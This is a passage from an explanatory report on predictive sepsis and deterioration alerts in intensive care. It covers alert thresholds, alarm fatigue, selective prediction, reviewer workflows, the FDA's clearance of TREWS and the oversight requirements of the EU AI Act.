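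To find out whether the responder matters, a trial would need to keep the model and alert threshold the same and vary only who gets the alert. A hospital could randomly assign half its wards to send alerts to the bedside nurse and the other half to send them to a rapid response team. In an ICU, the trial could compare sending alerts to the bedside nurse with sending them to a second nurse who has no assigned patients that shift, and count deaths and organ injuries among all patients on the unit.

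## Changes to alerts, workflow and rules that may reduce errors

Hospitals can send staff fewer alerts, change when clinicians see a prediction, or test a model on their own patients before anyone acts on its predictions. Researchers have tried few of these remedies in intensive care, and each has a drawback, usually extra staff time or missed cases. American and European regulators have written rules on automation bias, but these still depend on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes.

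### Setting a threshold that staff can keep up with

A low threshold gives a model high sensitivity, but this helps patients only if staff can check the alerts. When staff can't check every alert, they can sometimes find more septic patients with a higher threshold, even though the model flags fewer of them.

This example uses the second Epic model's results at Mass General Brigham. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 encounters a week, 29 of them with sepsis, and the model sends one alert per flagged patient. If each check takes seven minutes and staff can spare 12 hours a week, they can do about 103 checks.

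| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 60% |
| PPV | 11.4% | 20% |
| Alerts per week | 210 | 87 |
| True alerts per week | 24 | 17 |
| Hours needed to check every alert | 24.5 | 10 |
| Septic patients found in 12 hours of checking | 12 | 17 |

At the lower threshold, staff can check just under half the alerts. If they cannot tell in advance which ones are true, they find about half of the 24 septic patients:

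septic patients found = true alerts × (checks staff can make / alerts sent)

The formula applies whenever there are more alerts than staff can check. Under these assumptions, the best threshold is the lowest one at which staff can still check every alert. This misses six or seven septic patients a week whom the lower threshold would have flagged. Staff could find some of them by checking the highest scores first, but alerts arrive one at a time, and a nurse doesn't know whether a more urgent one will come in an hour.

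An ICU has far fewer patients, so the number flagged is less of a problem. With its sensitivity and specificity in critical care, BIAlert would flag about four patients a week on a unit with 600 admissions a year. Checking each of them once would take half an hour. The workload would become heavy only if the model kept alerting on the same patients.

### Silencing repeats and replacing alarms

According to figures the FDA (2026) published with its clearance of TREWS, the software raised 1,895 flags for only about 1,000 separate encounters, so nearly half the flags were repeats. A hospital could remove all the repeats by allowing one flag per stay, but if a patient's first flag came days too early, staff would get no warning when sepsis was about to begin. This problem appeared at Tufts, where a simulated eight-hour silence left the model barely better than chance at ranking patients.

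A hospital could instead end the silence early if the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert. It would need to test this rule on past records first, because a fluctuating score might end the silence repeatedly.

Predictions could also replace some bedside alarms. A model can combine several measurements, so it is less likely to raise an alarm because of a loose sensor or a cough. *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit using machine learning* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2020) describes the circulatory-failure model that Starke and colleagues discuss. On past records, the model raised an average of 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or 1.2 a day, compared with 187 a day from the monitors in San Francisco.

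That comparison makes the model look better than it should, because monitors also warn of dangerous heart rhythms and low oxygen. They detect problems that are already happening. If the man's noradrenaline runs out, his nurse needs the blood pressure alarm within seconds, whatever the model predicted that evening.

A unit that adds the model and keeps all its existing alarms therefore gives nurses slightly more alerts to answer. To reduce the number of alerts, it would have to switch off some blood pressure alarms or widen their limits. Past records cannot show whether that is safe, because staff at the time heard the alarms and responded to them.

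### Letting nurses set alarm limits

A simpler way to remove useless alarms is to set the alarm limits for each patient. In many Israeli hospitals only doctors may do this, although nurses spend far more time at the bedside. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when a hospital in Ashdod trained the nurses in its adult and paediatric ICUs to set monitor limits themselves.

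Pairs of nursing students watched each unit in half-hour sessions, first in the summer of 2022 and again in March 2024. They recorded whether anyone reacted to an alarm, counting even a glance at the monitor. The table covers alarms that sounded when no staff member was at the bedside:

| Unit and device | Response before | Response after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult ICU, monitor | 64.1% of 117 alarms | 44.9% of 78 | 0.012 |
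| Adult ICU, ventilator | 32.2% of 87 | 87.5% of 8 | 0.003 |
| Paediatric ICU, monitor | 64.9% of 77 | 69.2% of 133 | 0.63 |
| Paediatric ICU, ventilator | 63.6% of 11 | 60.0% of 5 | 1.00 |

The response rate to monitor alarms in the adult ICU fell by 19 percentage points, but the paper's abstract gives it as unchanged at 50%. The abstract apparently combines monitor and ventilator alarms, which had a joint response rate of about 50% before the change and 49% after. The monitor figure is the relevant one because nurses had gained control only over the monitor limits.

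The programme may not have caused that fall. Ventilator alarms in the adult unit dropped from 87 to 8 over a similar number of sessions, which new monitor limits cannot explain. The unit probably had different patients in the second period. The p-values are also valid only if the alarms were independent, but many came from the same patients in the same half-hour.

The programme also did not clearly reduce the number of alarms. Unattended monitor alarms fell from 9 to 6.5 per session in the adult unit but rose from about 8 to 17 in the paediatric unit. Ron and colleagues were studying how staff responded and did not set out to measure a reduction.

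In the adult unit, the share of nurses who said they regularly set limits themselves rose only from 10% to 17%, while in the paediatric unit it rose from 10% to 50%. The adult results are therefore a poor test of what happens when nurses take over setting the limits.

A larger share of staff in both units said afterwards that their sensitivity to alarms had decreased. In the adult unit the share rose from 29% (6 of 21) to 43% (6 of 14), but the number of people who said so was the same. Training about alarm fatigue may also have made staff more willing to report reduced sensitivity.

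The programme needed only a digital course, some face-to-face teaching and written limits for different kinds of patient. Half the nurses who answered in the paediatric unit and three quarters in the adult unit still consulted a doctor about limits. Fitting limits to patients remains a sensible idea, but this study does not show that it makes nurses respond better.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

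Selective prediction means that a model withholds output that is likely to be wrong. It targets commission errors, because clinicians cannot follow a wrong prediction that they never see. For example, COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego, labels patients as indeterminate instead of giving a score if their data differ too much from its training data.

Developers have usually estimated the benefit with simulations that assume clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. Nearly all worked in general hospital medicine, not intensive care.

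As in the team's earlier experiment with biased models, the participants read cases of acute respiratory failure online. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid through the kidneys) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They completed three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction the researchers had marked as likely to mislead.

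The team randomly assigned 125 participants to see every prediction. The other 134 did not see the misleading ones and instead read that "the model defers to you". Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that this message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was likely to mislead:

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Misleading prediction withheld |
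|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the misleading predictions removed nearly all the extra needless treatment they had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians left out 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the model deferred to them, which was as many as when they saw the misleading predictions.

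Some participants may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the box they had ticked. The predictions they could still see may also have drawn their attention. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may think mainly about pneumonia.

Experience with decision support tools may reduce errors. Clinicians who had never used such a tool missed treatment more often when the AI withheld its predictions than when they worked without AI. The increase was 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points among clinicians who had used one. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

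A real system would probably do worse than the one in the experiment. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones so that the system would be imperfect. A hospital's software has to estimate which predictions are wrong, usually from signs such as a borderline score, and it would still display high-confidence errors. The improvement from 50% to 55% is also uncertain, because the researchers compared each group with unaided decisions and not with the other group.

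Withholding predictions has another drawback for sepsis alerts. If a model gives no alert for the woman with pneumonia because it cannot assess her reliably, her nurse sees the same screen as if the risk were low. The screen could say "not assessed", but staff would then have one more message to read. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, missed treatment may do more harm than needless treatment. If the same is true of sepsis in intensive care, a model that withholds uncertain predictions could harm patients even while improving average accuracy.

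### Changing who sees the prediction, and when

Hospitals can also leave the model alone and change the work around it. The evidence for doing so varies:

| Change | Error it targets | Evidence from clinicians | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Following wrong advice | A small imaging experiment, with mixed results | Good advice also loses influence |
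| Dedicated reviewer sees alerts first | Alert fatigue at the bedside | Hospital programmes, none of which tested the reviewer separately | Salaries and some delay |
| Model runs silently before use | Unsuitable threshold or model | None, since clinicians do not see the output | Months without alerts |
| Hospital monitors the model after launch | Accuracy or response that worsens unnoticed | Mostly proposals | Analysts' time |

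Recording a judgement first reduced over-reliance in the puzzle experiment by Swaroop's team, though people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the same step with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The step did not make them slower overall. Answering first seems to make people more likely to keep their own view, which helps only when that view is better than the AI's.

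The method suits a treatment recommender. The record software could prompt a doctor to enter a noradrenaline dose before it displays the recommended one. This would also record how much the advice changed the doctor's decision, which hospital records usually don't show.

Alerts are harder to handle this way because they often arrive before the nurse has formed an opinion. Nurses could enter "worried" or "not worried" with the hourly measurements, so that their judgement is already recorded when an alert fires. A nurse with two patients would make 24 extra entries in a 12-hour shift, and might soon make them without thinking.

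A dedicated reviewer moves the first check away from the bedside, as in the Kaiser Permanente and *Sepsis Watch* programmes. The effect on the alerts that bedside staff receive is:

PPV after review = (PPV × t) / (PPV × t + (1 − PPV) × f)

Here t is the share of true alerts that the reviewer passes on, and f is the share of false ones. Suppose the PPV is 13% and the reviewer passes on 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. The bedside staff then receive 38 of every 100 alerts, and the PPV rises to 31%. The reviewer also holds back about one true alert for every 100 alerts the model generates.

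Covering one reviewer post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time nurses, not counting leave. The reviewer also receives all the false alerts that the bedside nurses no longer see, so alert fatigue may move to the reviewer. Someone reading the record in another room can't see signs such as mottled skin. A reviewer who walks the unit without assigned patients could examine the patient, but would still have to interrupt the nurse to ask what had changed.

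### Testing a model silently and watching it afterwards

A hospital can learn how many alerts to expect, and how many would be right, by running a model without showing staff the results. It can then choose its own threshold instead of copying another hospital's.

A single ICU can estimate an alert's PPV fairly quickly, but estimating its sensitivity takes much longer. If 5.6% of patients develop sepsis in the earlier example of a unit with 600 admissions a year, BIAlert would flag about 217 patients a year, enough to estimate a PPV of 13% to within 4 or 5 percentage points. But the unit would have only about 34 septic patients a year. If the model caught 80% of them, the 95% margin of error on that sensitivity would be about ±13 points. Reducing it to ±5 points would take more than seven years of data, so small units need to pool theirs.

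During a silent run, staff don't see the correct alerts either. The run also cannot show how nurses will respond, whether they will tire of the alerts or whether any patient will benefit.

After an alert system launches, the usual accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the alerts change what happens to patients. Hospitals can avoid this problem by tracking simpler measures: the number of alerts per patient each day, the share that staff answer and how long they take to respond. A daily count would have revealed the jump in Epic alerts when COVID-19 arrived long before anyone could have measured a change in PPV.

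None of these counts shows the septic patients the model missed. To find them, someone has to review a sample of patients who never triggered an alert. Sepsis is rare in that group, so the reviewer must read many records to find each missed case.

### American rules on urgent decisions

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software escapes regulation only if it meets four criteria:

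1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. The agency replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and issued the current text on 29 January.

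In the current text, the FDA (2026) warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission. It reasons that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, even if its output is well explained.

Most predictive alerts in intensive care count as devices on this reading. The FDA's examples include software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and sends an alert, and software that warns of deterioration based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. A program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation cannot. By the same logic, a program that recommends a vasopressor dose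 for the next hour would also be a device.

The revision changed the legal argument more than the result for these products. According to Cooley, it moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, but left some in at least one place, perhaps by mistake.

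The FDA states the link between urgency and over-reliance more firmly than the experiments support. A countdown made pathologists rely on AI only slightly more, and the larger effect was found in lay people solving puzzles. The agency's practical point holds even if the effect is small, because a nurse with two unstable patients cannot review the basis for a sepsis score. It therefore makes sense to have someone examine the software before she uses it.

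Bayesian Health (2026), the company that sells TREWS, claims that its product is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance, and that the agency has not historically overseen such tools. If so, hundreds of hospitals had been using the Epic sepsis model for years without clearance.

### What the clearance of TREWS establishes

The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026, and the company announced the clearance on 12 May. CIDRAP identifies the device as TREWS. It places a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in an adult patient's record. Under the FDA's terms, staff should not rely on the flag alone to judge whether a patient has sepsis.

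The FDA cleared TREWS through its 510(k) process, which means the agency found it "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. That product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, gives a single score to patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, and its maker has not validated it in ICUs. TREWS continuously monitors all adults, including those in intensive care, but the FDA accepted that these differences raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

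The supporting study covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Doctors reviewed the records of possibly septic patients to decide who had sepsis and when it began. The results are less flattering than those in the company's announcement, which come from research published in 2022:

| | Company announcement | Study behind the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 79.4% |
| Correct alerts | 1 in 3, confirmed by physicians | 11.7% of flags |
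| Deaths | 18% lower when clinicians acted in time | Not reported |

The two rates of correct alerts measure different things. In the earlier research, treating clinicians confirmed the alerts, whereas the later study checked every flag, including repeats, against the reviewers' date of sepsis onset. When each encounter is counted once, about 19% of flagged patients in the later study had sepsis around the time of a flag.

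The company had set a target in advance for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met the target at 89.5% (95% CI 88.8 to 90.2%), but sensitivity missed it, with an interval of 74.2 to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the product based on its overall performance, including the results for individual flags.

TREWS's sensitivity of 79.4% includes flags that appeared up to 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. Some of those flags may have come when staff were already treating the sepsis, so the figure does not show how often TREWS gave early warning. The published summary also pools all patients, so it gives no separate accuracy figures for intensive care.

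The clearance shows that the FDA reviewed the software's accuracy, cybersecurity and usability, and that the company has a plan for monitoring it on the market. Under the plan, the company will track accuracy per encounter and per flag, investigate any decline and inform users. According to its database, the FDA did not authorize a predetermined change control plan, which would have let the company make agreed updates without a new application. If the company retrains the model, it will have to decide whether the change needs another FDA review.

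The clearance does not show that TREWS saves lives, because the supporting study did not measure patient outcomes and the 18% figure comes from the earlier comparison of quick and slow responses. A hospital buying the software for its ICU would still need to find out how often it is correct in that unit and what nurses do when it is wrong.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

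A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under the EU AI Act if an outside body must assess it before sale, as it must for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that was in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), has delayed the requirements. The part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

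For medical devices, that is a year later than planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Legislators considered removing medical devices from the group that must meet the high-risk requirements directly, but left them in. Makers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and existing medical device rules.

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may do little to prevent it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial were still vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training on AI. The power to override a system helps only if clinicians notice that it is wrong. The article does not set a minimum time for checking a prediction or a maximum number of alerts per nurse, although both would affect whether clinicians notice errors.

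### Whether a clinician in charge will catch the error

Three safeguards rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors: the FDA's warning against using a flag as the sole basis for a decision, the right to override in Article 14, and the model that defers to a doctor. The selective prediction experiment shows how often this can fail. About half of clinicians' treatment decisions were wrong when they saw a misleading prediction, compared with 38% when they worked without AI on the same kinds of decisions. Clinicians who ignored the software completely would therefore still have chosen the wrong treatment for many of these patients.

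A model and a clinician may misjudge the same patients because both rely on the same unclear X-ray or incomplete record. Suppose 50 of a program's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the errors are extreme doses and doctors catch 83% of them, as in the Imperial simulation, they miss eight or nine. They would miss 25 if the errors were plausible and they caught half.

Adding a second person to check doses helps less if that person's judgment isn't independent. If a nurse independently caught half of the remaining 25 errors, 12 or 13 would reach patients. But a nurse who knows that both the software and the doctor chose a dose has more reason to accept it, and if she always did, all 25 would reach patients.

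Safeguards that need no human attention work at any hour, however busy the unit is, but they can miss plausible errors. An infusion pump that blocks any dose above a set maximum would stop a tenfold overdose of noradrenaline, which most doctors would also stop, but it would allow a dose that was a third too high. For plausible errors, another test may help more than another opinion. For example, before giving two litres of fluid to the woman with pneumonia, the doctor could look at her heart with ultrasound, which might show that it was failing.

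Regulators could also measure how often clinicians catch wrong flags instead of assuming it. The tests behind the TREWS clearance examined whether users understood and could operate the software, but the clearance summary reports no test of how often they recognised a wrong flag. A maker could give ICU nurses a simulated shift with two patients, a realistic number of alarms and a few wrong flags among the correct ones. It could then publish the share of wrong flags that led to treatment and the share of correct flags that the nurses dismissed.
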